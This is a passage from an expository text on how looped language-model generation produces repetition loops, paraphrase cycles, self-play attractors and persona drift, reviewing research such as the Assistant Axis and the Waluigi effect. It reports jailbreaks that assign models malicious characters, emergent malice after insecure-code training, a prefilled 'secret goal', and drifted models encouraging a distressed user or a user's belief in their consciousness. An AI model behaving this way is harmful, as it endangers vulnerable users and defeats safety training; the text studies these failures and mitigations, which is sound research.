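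The gap between teacher and student suggests that the loops come from imperfect learning, since a perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop as often as QwQ-32B does. Pipis and colleagues use their diagram to show how this can happen. Five paths lead away from the junction, one of which ends at the goal. The training walk takes the correct path with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A network that cannot work out which path is correct divides the 0.7 equally among the five, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start is easy to learn, so it keeps its 0.3 and becomes the most probable choice. Under greedy choice, the walk then returns to the start every time it reaches the junction. The trained network found the goal in 5 per cent of greedy runs, well below the 20 per cent it would have scored by picking a path at random.

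A chain of thought can also get stuck repeating itself. When a model can't find the next step of a proof, it spreads its probability over many possible steps, so restating a known fact may be the most probable single option. In one greedy answer to an AIME problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word until it reached the length limit. QwQ-32B, given the text just before the final loop, continued without getting stuck.

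Random sampling quickly moves a walk away from the junction, because the five paths together still have a probability of 0.7. But it doesn't make the network better at picking the correct path. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the trained network took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner took 25. Real student models also wrote longer answers than their teachers at high temperature, when few were still looping. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

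A further experiment shows that a model can keep making the same choice without having learned to favour repetition. The researchers trained a network on walks that chose among the five paths at random. The network's probabilities were slightly uneven, perhaps 0.25 for one path and 0.15 for another, and stayed much the same each time the walk returned to the junction. Greedy choice therefore picked the same path repeatedly and reached the goal in only 44 per cent of runs, compared with about 99 per cent at higher temperatures.

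At least part of this bias must come from the network itself rather than from self-conditioning, because the network's second preference also stayed the same in 60 per cent of consecutive visits, even though greedy choice never selects it. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried paths removed the loops altogether.

The evidence comes from open models released in 2025 or earlier. The diagram is deliberately simplified. The real answers contained several patterns at once, and Pipis and colleagues could not fully separate them.

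### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

The loops so far consist of tokens within one text. Software can also create a larger loop by using the whole output of one rollout as the prompt for the next. Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, on 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs, along with 400 Chinese sentences.

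The text tended to alternate between two forms, even though a sentence can be reworded in a great many ways. For example, in a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote in round 7 that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard". In round 8 it changed this to "acts as a protection", and in round 9 it went back to calling the filibuster a safeguard.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. If $d$ is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to run from 0 (identical) to 1, and $x_k$ is the version after round $k$, the score over $M$ rounds is

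$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{d(x_1, x_3) + d(x_2, x_4) + \dots + d(x_{M-2}, x_M)}{M-2}.$$

On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. Comparing all pairs of rounds shows that there is a cycle, because even-numbered versions resemble one another more than they resemble the odd-numbered ones. The score alone doesn't prove this, since a text that never changed would also score 1.

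These cycles likely come from the task itself. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so if the most natural rewording of A is B, and the most natural rewording of B is A, the text will alternate between them. Self-reinforcement within a text can't explain the cycles, because each round starts afresh and the model sees only the latest version. Wang and colleagues tested the task-based explanation by also showing the model the version before last and asking for something different from both. The cycle then had three steps instead of two. Other tasks that are easy to reverse, such as translating back and forth or polishing a text, also gave two-step cycles.

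To break the cycles, the researchers tried choosing at random among four prompts in each round and alternating among four models, but neither worked. Higher temperatures made successive versions differ more, but the two-step pattern persisted until the text became nonsense. The table shows how some other changes affected paragraphs.

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
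| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting 5% at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The procedure probably strengthened the pattern. In each round, the software generated ten candidates and carried forward the most probable one, which removed much of the randomness that could have broken the pattern. The cycles weakened when the software picked a candidate at random instead. The main experiments also include no human comparison, and a person who had to reword the previous sentence 15 times might well end up alternating too.

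*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports less uniform behaviour in a similar experiment. With repeated rephrasing and round-trip translation, some texts settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new sentences when the run ended. Repetition could increase or reduce the variety of the output, depending on the temperature and the starting sentence. A two-step cycle is therefore one possible outcome of repeated rewriting, and the settings Wang and colleagues used made it likely.

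### Models in conversation with copies of themselves

Two copies of a model can also reply to each other, with no human adding new text. The best-known case is the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's testing and behaviour. Two copies left to talk freely repeatedly drifted towards the same kind of ending. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) describe these conversations as moving from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols drawn from an extremely small vocabulary.

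One proposed explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every reply were 10 per cent warmer than the last, the twentieth would be almost seven times as warm as the start, whereas the warmth would fade if each reply were 5 per cent cooler. A bias too small to notice in a single reply could therefore determine where a long conversation ends. Another suggestion is that without a human partner the model falls back on whichever way of talking its training reinforced most. The published transcripts fit both explanations. Researchers could test them by starting some conversations in a hostile tone and checking whether the hostility grows or gives way to gratitude.

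Ko and Geiping had two models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, one in support and one opposed, with the same reference arguments available to both. The two sides were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). The ten models they list include versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Nemotron, mostly small or inexpensive ones. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, and for only ten turns.

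The researchers used a program that turns each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for replies with similar content. They subtracted the average for each topic so that the result reflected the model more than the topic. When plotted, the self-play debates start in a shared region and then separate, and each model ends up in its own area. This also happened when both copies of a model had the neutral role of "discussant", so the debate format did not cause it. When the researchers repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, they ended in similar areas.

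The main score for how well these areas are separated is less convincing. For each model A, it divides the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model B by the spread of A's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But with $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the two spreads and $D$ for the distance between the two centres, the score works out as

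$$\frac{W_A + W_B + D^2}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A}.$$

This score can't be less than 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Of the eight models with published scores, four are below 2, including Grok 4.1 at 1.55 and Nemotron at 1.50. The repeated seeds and the plots are better evidence that the models differ, although the plots show only two of 384 dimensions.

In mixed play, the two models usually ended up closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself. The distance between them shrank by 24 per cent on average across 17 pairs. It shrank by 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67.

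Some of this movement may be a statistical artefact. If a model's self-play debate ended unusually far from the partner's endpoint, a second debate would on average end nearer to that endpoint, whoever the partner was. This objection applies less to the shrinking distances and the changes in style. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, rated each turn for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did, scoring 0.33 in self-play compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Models that debated with Claude Haiku also started commenting on the conversation more.

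Opinions behaved differently from style. After every turn, the models filled in a questionnaire that scored their opinions from 1 to 5. In the neutral discussions, each model settled at its own level rather than becoming steadily more extreme. If copies of a model always amplified each other's leanings, their scores should have moved towards 1 or 5. Amplification might still explain Claude Opus 4's gratitude, but it does not seem to happen in general when models talk to themselves.

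### Is "attractor" more than an analogy?

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system moves toward from nearby states. A marble in a bowl, for example, settles at the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a small push. Applying this to text requires a measure of how far apart two texts are. Jan K defines an attractor sequence as one from which small changes in the starting text do not lead to substantially different continuations, but leaves the measure of distance open.

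The choice of measure can change the result. By edit distance, the paraphrased sentences alternate between two states. By a measure of meaning, they hardly move, because the safeguard and the protection are the same idea, so the cycle counts as a single resting point. Ko and Geiping use a measure that falls between wording and meaning. The boundaries between models could shift under another measure, although they report a similar pattern with one alternative.

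The paraphrase cycles are most like the marble in the bowl. Many starting sentences led to them, and they continued even when 5 per cent of the text was replaced with synonyms in every round. They also continued when the model was changed, whereas the one reasoning loop that Pipis and colleagues handed to a stronger model did not. This difference fits the explanations above, in which a two-step cycle comes from the task itself, whatever the model, and the reasoning loop arose because the student model could not find a step that the teacher could.

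The comparison to an attractor is looser for conversations. Ko and Geiping call their regions "attractor-like" and describe this as an analogy. They take the last of 20 turns as the endpoint, so it isn't known whether the models would still be in the same region after 40. They also didn't disturb a self-play debate partway through to see whether it returned to its region. A model with a fixed style that took a few turns to stop being influenced by the wording of the opening statement would produce much the same plots, without anything drawing it back.

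The word would mean more if it came with predictions. In the two-state example, the rates of entering and leaving a loop are enough to predict how much of a long rollout will be repetitive, and a longer run can prove the prediction wrong. Pipis and colleagues counted how many answers contained loops, but not how often a model got out of one, so the rate of leaving is still missing for real models.

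## Why does generated text keep to one character, and when does the character drift?

A character can be an attractor too. If a story opens in a nurse's voice, the next page is usually in the same voice, even though the loop draws each token separately and only the text records who is speaking. Early in this process, many characters still fit the text, as Shanahan and colleagues described. Sampling then reduces them to one.

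Suppose a text begins "I have worked here for twenty years", and a nurse, a teacher and a prison guard are equally likely to have written it. The loop then samples "and the night shifts". A nurse would continue this way 10 per cent of the time, a guard 8 per cent and a teacher 0.1 per cent. Next it samples a phrase about "my patients", which has a probability of 20 per cent for the nurse, 1 per cent for the teacher and 0.5 per cent for the guard. (All the figures are invented.)

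| Text so far | Nurse | Teacher | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "and the night shifts" | 55% | 0.6% | 44% |
| "my patients" | 98% | 0.05% | 2% |

This is the same inference that made one error point to a careless writer. If $c$ stands for a speaker, the probability of a whole text is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_c P(c) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c).$$

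The right-hand side also describes picking a speaker at the start and having that speaker write the whole text. Plain sampling at temperature 1, which draws one token at a time from the mixture, therefore produces the same texts with the same probabilities. One rollout in three ends up in the nurse's voice. As in twenty questions, the finished text reads as if a hidden choice had been made at the start, although the network made none.

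How fast the text settles on one character depends on how differently the candidates write. If each sentence is typically twice as likely from the nurse as from her closest rival, ten sentences make the odds about 1,000 to 1. Two speakers who write identically stay equally probable however long the text runs. Real text doesn't fit the formula exactly, because novels contain dialogue and web pages contain replies. A network therefore learns when speakers change as well as how each one talks.

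### A speaker chosen in advance

A chatbot is already likely to write as a particular character before the loop samples its first token. Developers first achieved this with prompts alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early assistant whose prompt contained fourteen earlier conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. A base model given this prompt was likely to continue with another helpful reply. Post-training builds this tendency into the weights, so the prompt no longer has to supply the examples.

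In this example, post-training raises the starting probability of one speaker. If the assistant starts at 99.9 per cent, the context has to be about 1,000 times more likely under another speaker before the two speakers are equally likely. Ten sentences that are each twice as likely under the other speaker would be enough, and a single request to talk like a pirate might be too.

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, a long essay on the assistant character and its history, examines who this default speaker is. Ko and Geiping summarise its argument as follows. Post-training never defines the assistant coherently, so it remains an underspecified fictional character, and the network fills the gaps with patterns from pre-training and from inconsistent examples of assistant behaviour. A fictional nurse can draw on a great many texts about nurses. An AI assistant of this kind had far less to draw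 on before such assistants existed.

One reader's comment on *the void* highlights the idea that what people say about language models fills in some of a chatbot's character. If so, public discussion of chatbots helps shape later ones. Another commenter, evhub, agreed with nearly all of the essay but doubted that talking about possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, make a related claim that is easier to test. They argue that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict how a training example will affect the model, they ask what sort of character would give the example's response to its prompt. They expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character in other situations too.

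This fits some otherwise puzzling results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to produce text expressing a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Someone who plants security flaws in other people's code is more likely than average to be malicious. Another team trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then wrote that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century.

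An explanation based on what "sort of person" would do something might have fitted other outcomes just as well. A stronger test is to change the apparent motive while keeping the behaviour the same. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model broadly malicious. If the code itself had been responsible, the wording of the request should have mattered much less.

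Models also make mistakes that suit a human character better than a computer program. One Claude model, running a small vending business, promised to deliver a customer's goods in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. In another case, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, a goal familiar from stories about AI. This supports nostalgebraist's point about where the details of the character come from, but it is poor evidence that the model has such a goal, because the inserted words required it to name one.

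Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. They leave open whether the network could have aims beyond the character's.

### Instructions that fade

Developers often use the system prompt to describe a speaker other than the default. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long a chatbot follows such an instruction. They gave two copies of the same chatbot separate system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, the copy playing the user might be told to sound very happy, and the copy playing the agent to reply only in French.

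To check the agent at a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message in that round with a fixed test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the agent answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. The 100 system prompts covered languages, answer formats, characters, facts to remember and multiple-choice replies.

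In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the one given to its partner, a simulated user. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its adherence to its instruction still fell by about 10 per cent. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the simulated user had no instruction, and concluded that the user's instruction did not cause the drift.

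Their explanation concerns how much attention the network gives to earlier tokens. In each attention head, the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ on all tokens up to position $t$ add up to 1. The share that goes to a system prompt of $m$ tokens is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_{t,i}.$$

In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the measured share of attention going to the prompt stayed nearly constant within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly, the share would fall steadily as the text grew, and a 100-token prompt would get 10 per cent after 1,000 tokens and 2.5 per cent after 4,000.

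Li and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. They treat tokens as directions in space and prove that, in a simplified transformer, the tokens a model generates stay close to the region its prompt occupies. A user's tokens can point anywhere, so they enlarge the region and weaken the prompt's influence. This would make the user's words the main cause of the decay. However, the simplified transformer leaves out many components of a real one, and the proof about user tokens assumes that they point in random directions.

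The researchers then changed the attention weights directly, using a method called split-softmax. It replaces the prompt's share of attention $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The method made Llama 2 follow its instruction better but somewhat reduced its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and late in the conversation it worked better than split-softmax.

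These results show that more attention to an instruction strengthens its effect, but not that the loss of attention caused the drift. The agent's earlier replies could also have contributed, since each reply in English makes another one more likely. Nobody tested this by replacing those replies with ones that followed the instruction.

Instructions also fade in models other than these two old ones. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work by Robinette and colleagues, who found that models of several designs comply less as conversations get longer. It also cites Yan and colleagues, who found that models stop following users' constraints and eventually revert to their default way of responding.

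### Larger models and invented lives

A model can drift from its character without being told to forget it. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of identical models discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regrets and their relationship with their mother. The themes came from a psychological study of how strangers become close. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, each model filled in 14 questionnaires about personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. The researchers counted a trait as steady if statistical tests found no significant change across the three points.

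They ran 20 conversations for each of nine models. The table adds up their results for 40 traits.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had 7 steady traits and GPT-4o had 5. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more and that size matters more than family. The first conclusion fits all three families, but the second depends heavily on the smallest Llama model. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model had far more steady traits than Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, and Llama did not drift more at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

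A model that answers a questionnaire erratically can also show no significant change, which further weakens the count of steady traits. The same problem affects the comparison with assigned personas. Llama 405B had 7 steady traits without an assigned personality and 10 or 16 with one, depending on the kind of personality, while GPT-4o had 5 without one and 2 or 6 with one. But these tests used only ten conversations per condition, which makes a real change harder to detect.

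The difference between sizes may come from how the models answered. In the transcripts, small models tended to answer that they were an AI or explain the theme in general terms, while larger models invented memories, regrets and relatives. Choi and colleagues think these inventions then served as information about who the speaker was. This is plausible if the assistant is as underspecified as nostalgebraist argues. A question about the assistant's mother has no true answer within the character, so a model that answers as if she existed has to invent biographical details, which then become part of the context. The researchers did not test this by removing the invented details and measuring again.

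### The Assistant Axis

Questionnaires depend on what a model writes about itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the character in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which all have public weights. At each layer and token, the model's current state is a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can treat as a point in space.

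The researchers listed 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined each prompt with 240 questions, such as how the speaker viewed people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. They used another model to check whether each reply expressed the role. For the replies that did, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens to get a single point for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself.

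Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluators' end, 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role. It lay somewhere in the middle on the other main directions.

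Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the difference between the average activation of the default assistant and the average over fully played roles:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bar{h}_r.$$

A reply's position on the axis is how far its average activation extends in the direction $v$. A low position means the activation resembles those from role-play more than those from ordinary assistance.

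To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they added multiples of it to the activations while the models wrote. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real name and developer. After a push, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. After a stronger push, it said it was a coder called C-17 who prayed to a god of code. Pushing towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in this test assigned the model a malicious character.

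The axis partly predates post-training. Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base models. When they steered the base models towards the assistant end, completions of "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Marks and colleagues would expect this if post-training selects from characters that the network can already produce. Jack Lindsey is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

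To study drift, the researchers had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three tested models. For each pairing of simulated user and tested model, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within the assistant's range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users, without any attempt at a jailbreak.

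Models farther from the assistant end were more likely to give harmful answers, though distance did not always lead to harm. The researchers had models answer an ordinary question in one of the 275 roles, then asked for something dangerous, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies, with coefficients from 0.39 to 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant end, but demons gave harmful answers more often. The role prompt was still in the context for the second question, so this correlation can't separate the effect of the model's position from that of the prompt.

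### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then prevented the activations from moving too far, a method they call activation capping. With $h$ for the activation at a given layer and $\tau$ for the lowest position allowed, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

If $v$ has length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the activation's position on the axis. Suppose the limit is 5. An activation at 8 stays as it is, because the minimum is 0. An activation at 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the rule adds $2v$, which moves the activation up to 5 and changes nothing else about it.

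Lu and colleagues tried many limits and groups of layers. The best setting applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with a limit close to the average position of normal assistant replies, so the rule also alters a good share of ordinary replies. They report that the rule cut harmful replies to jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without reducing performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

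The DeepLearning.AI summary *large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* reports that the share of harmful responses fell by about half, from 83 to 41 per cent for Qwen and from 65 to 33 per cent for Llama. By either account, the models still complied with many harmful requests. The researchers also chose the setting using the same kinds of test that they report, which tends to make it look better than it is.

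Capping also changed the course of long conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama's replies to a distressed user became more intimate and eventually endorsed a wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed both conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on, Qwen hedged about its consciousness, and Llama acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

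The experiments show that activity along this direction affects what the models write. They covered three models, none of which was a frontier model, and Qwen's reasoning mode was off. Reasoning before each reply might bring a model back to its usual character, or it might give the drift more text in which to develop.

### Whose words move the model?

In all these studies, the other party writes half the conversation. A model that moves away from the assistant end might be reacting to an unhappy user or to its own increasingly intimate replies.

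Lu and colleagues predicted the position of each reply from the user's latest message alone. The message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies tended to have high positions when the user asked for checklists or technical explanations, and low positions when the user disclosed emotions or demanded that the model describe its own experience.

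The figure of 10 per cent might suggest that something other than the user's message drives the movement. But it could arise even if nothing except the latest message carried weight. Let $a$ be the share of variation in position that the latest message explains, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the positions predicted from two consecutive messages. If all other variation is independent from turn to turn, the message explains this share of the change:

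$$\frac{a(1-\rho)^2}{2a(1-\rho) + 2(1-a)}.$$

For $a = 0.65$ and $\rho = 0.55$, that comes to 0.10. Consecutive messages from one person are usually alike, so a correlation of this size would not be surprising.

The regression doesn't rule out an effect from the model's own words. They might account for some of the unexplained variation, and they also influence what the user writes next. A user who gets a tender reply may answer with a more intimate message, and the whole effect would then be attributed to that message. Capping doesn't isolate the effect of the model's words either, because it changes both the model's earlier replies and the activations during the current one.

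A cleaner experiment would change only the conversation history, not the network. The researchers already have two sets of replies to the same emotional messages, one that drifted and one produced with capping on. They could put each set in the context in turn, switch capping off, ask the same final question and measure the next reply. A second pair of conversations would combine each set of replies with neutral user messages. The table shows an invented result, on a scale where 100 is the assistant's usual position.

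| User's earlier messages | Drifted replies in the context | Assistant-like replies in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 20 | 70 |
| Neutral | 60 | 100 |

Here the model's own replies would account for 40 or 50 points and the user's messages for 30 or 40. The neutral row is harder to produce, because a tender reply to a request for a checklist makes little sense, and that incoherence might itself shift the model's character. The emotional row alone would show whether a model recovers once its own drifted words are removed.

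Existing evidence suggests that the other party's words have considerable influence. Llama 2 adopted its partner's instruction, and most of the mixed pairs in the debates run by Ko and Geiping ended closer together than the same models did in self-play. Inserted replies seem to have less influence in at least one setting. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted an uncharacteristic preference into an earlier assistant turn, models often returned to their usual choice. But those preferences were harmless, and a single inserted turn puts much less pressure on a model than an hour of intimate conversation.

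### Does drift run one way?

In 2023, Nardo gave the name "Waluigi effect" to the idea that a helpful character tends to turn into its hostile opposite and stay that way. In Nintendo's games, Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of the hero Luigi. The argument starts from the premise that a deceptive character can behave exactly like a sincere one indefinitely, so friendly words never rule out deception. A single hostile act does rule out sincerity, because a sincere character would not behave like a villain.

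*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* turns this into a toy model with two kinds of token, friendly (F) and unfriendly (U). The network assigns probabilities to two possible speakers, Luigi and Waluigi. Luigi always writes F. Waluigi usually writes F but may write U at any step, and once there is a U in the window he writes only U. The network updates the speakers' probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the loop samples from the resulting mixture.

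Once the loop samples a U, Luigi's probability becomes zero, no later text can raise it, and every later token is U. Nardo therefore concludes that the model ends up writing only U, whatever the starting text.

That conclusion depends on the finite window as much as on the asymmetry. Suppose Waluigi starts with a probability of 10 per cent and reveals himself at each step with probability $r = 0.1$. (Nardo's argument does not depend on these figures.) If no token ever left the window, sampling from the mixture would be the same as choosing a speaker at the start. Waluigi would appear in 10 per cent of rollouts, and the other 90 per cent would stay friendly forever, because each further F would lower Waluigi's probability.

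With a window of $K$ tokens, the evidence for Luigi stops growing when the window is full. The chance that the next token is U then stays at

$$r \cdot \frac{0.1\,(1-r)^K}{0.1\,(1-r)^K + 0.9},$$

which is above zero, so a U must eventually come.

| Window | Chance of U at each step, after a window full of F | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.4% | about 270 tokens |
| 100 tokens | 0.00003% | about 3.4 million tokens |
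| 1,000 tokens | about $2 \times 10^{-48}$ | about $5 \times 10^{47}$ tokens |

A longer window therefore makes the friendly state harder to leave. The hostile state is permanent once reached, but with a window of ordinary length the loop would almost never reach it after a long friendly run. Most of the risk is near the start, when the text still gives little evidence of which character is speaking. A Waluigi who rarely reveals himself could take much longer to rule out.

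The one-way result depends on assuming that Luigi never writes U and that an exposed Waluigi never writes F. Suppose instead that Luigi writes U once in a thousand tokens. After 50 friendly tokens and one U, the probability of Waluigi is then about 6 per cent instead of 100, because the U could plausibly be an occasional lapse. If an exposed Waluigi sometimes writes F, later friendly tokens can lower that probability again. Human writing contains both irritable good people and villains who reform, so a network that predicts it well should not give either a probability of zero.

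A sincere character can also imitate a hostile one. An assistant that plays a villain at a user's request and then helps with a spreadsheet has kept the same character throughout. Pre-training text includes actors and novelists who do the same, and post-training adds many more examples of dropping a role when the task changes.

Lu and colleagues observed such a return. They used a jailbreak to turn Qwen into a broker of inside information, and it began giving unethical advice. The simulated user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen moved back along the axis with each explanation until it was within the assistant's range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the rollouts, although the jailbreak and its own earlier answers were still in the context. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an attractor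 at the assistant's end of the axis.

This is one conversation with one model, and the user's requests did much to bring the model back to its usual character. It is still a direct counterexample to the claim that the change is permanent, and Yan and colleagues also found that models revert to their defaults. This reversion can be unwelcome to developers. A bad-tempered game character may turn polite for the same reason that a jailbroken model starts refusing again.

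In other conversations, the drift did not reverse. Qwen stayed far from the assistant end throughout the discussion of its consciousness, while the user kept pressing for more. To run a test that could disprove the Waluigi claim, researchers would need to stop that pressure after different numbers of turns and count how often the model returns to the assistant end. If hostile characters are absorbing, that rate should fall towards zero as the hostile stretch gets longer.

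## Can the looped system be an agent if a single pass is not?

When Qwen drops its role as a broker of inside information and refuses to help with a fake passport, it is natural to say that Qwen, or its character, chose to refuse. A common objection is that the network is a function that takes a text and returns probabilities for the next token. On this view, such a function has no aims and takes no actions, so it is a tool, like a calculator, and so is anything built from it.

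Definitions of "agent" vary, but most include pursuing a goal and changing course when something gets in the way. A single forward pass hardly qualifies, since it ends before anything can get in its way. Concluding that nothing built from the network can be an agent commits the fallacy of composition, because it denies a property to a whole on the grounds that its parts lack it. A thermostat's switch, for example, only compares two temperatures and cannot keep a room at 20 degrees by itself. The switch, the heater and the room together can, because each comparison affects the temperature that the switch reads next.

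The opposite error, the fallacy of division, is assuming that a part has a property because the whole has it. If a coding assistant works for an hour until a program passes its tests, it doesn't follow that the network wants the tests to pass. Similarly, a thermostat switch that keeps a room at 20 degrees when connected to a heater would drive the room away from 20 degrees if connected to a cooler.

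Avoiding both errors doesn't settle whether the looped system can be an agent. A loop alone doesn't make a system an agent. If a network only ever predicts another zero, its output is fed back as input at every step, but the system pursues no goal.

### Engines, characters and loops

In *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a 2020 collection of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them, and suggested that perhaps we should assess the systems it drives for agency instead. Amanda Askell gave an example of this flexibility in the same collection. GPT-3 writes as Sarah and praises science when the prompt introduces the speaker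 as Sarah, who likes science, but writes as Bob and criticizes it when the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

Janus quoted Chalmers's passage in 2022 and likewise placed goals in the characters. In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo instead places agency in the loop, saying that a single pass is unlikely to be an agent and that the looped system is more likely to be one, but leaves the argument for a later article. The loop's greater computing power is relevant because pursuing a goal takes some computation, but it isn't enough to make the system an agent. A laptop can run almost any program, and most of the programs it runs don't pursue goals.

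Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a wider loop that runs through the world. People publish text that chatbots wrote, later models train on it, and models with web access can read it much sooner. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with active inference, a theory in which the brain predicts what it will sense and also acts to make its predictions come true. They expect that as feedback gets faster and richer, models will learn more about themselves, because a concept of "self" helps explain where some of the text comes from. They also expect models to make the world more like their predictions. For example, if a model finds a good way to explain a formula, users might repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next round of training would then strengthen whatever computation produced it.

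Kulveit and colleagues label these expectations speculative and add that none of them requires a model to want anything. The claim about self-knowledge is plausible, because a network that must predict a web full of chatbot text does better if it has learned how chatbots write. So far, though, models have recognised their own writing only inconsistently. The claim about pulling the world is harder to connect with agency, because next-token training rewards the new network for predicting the popular explanation but doesn't reward the old network for having spread it. An explanation can therefore survive from one generation of models to the next without any network having learned to spread it.

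### Why pre-training gives the output no stake in what follows

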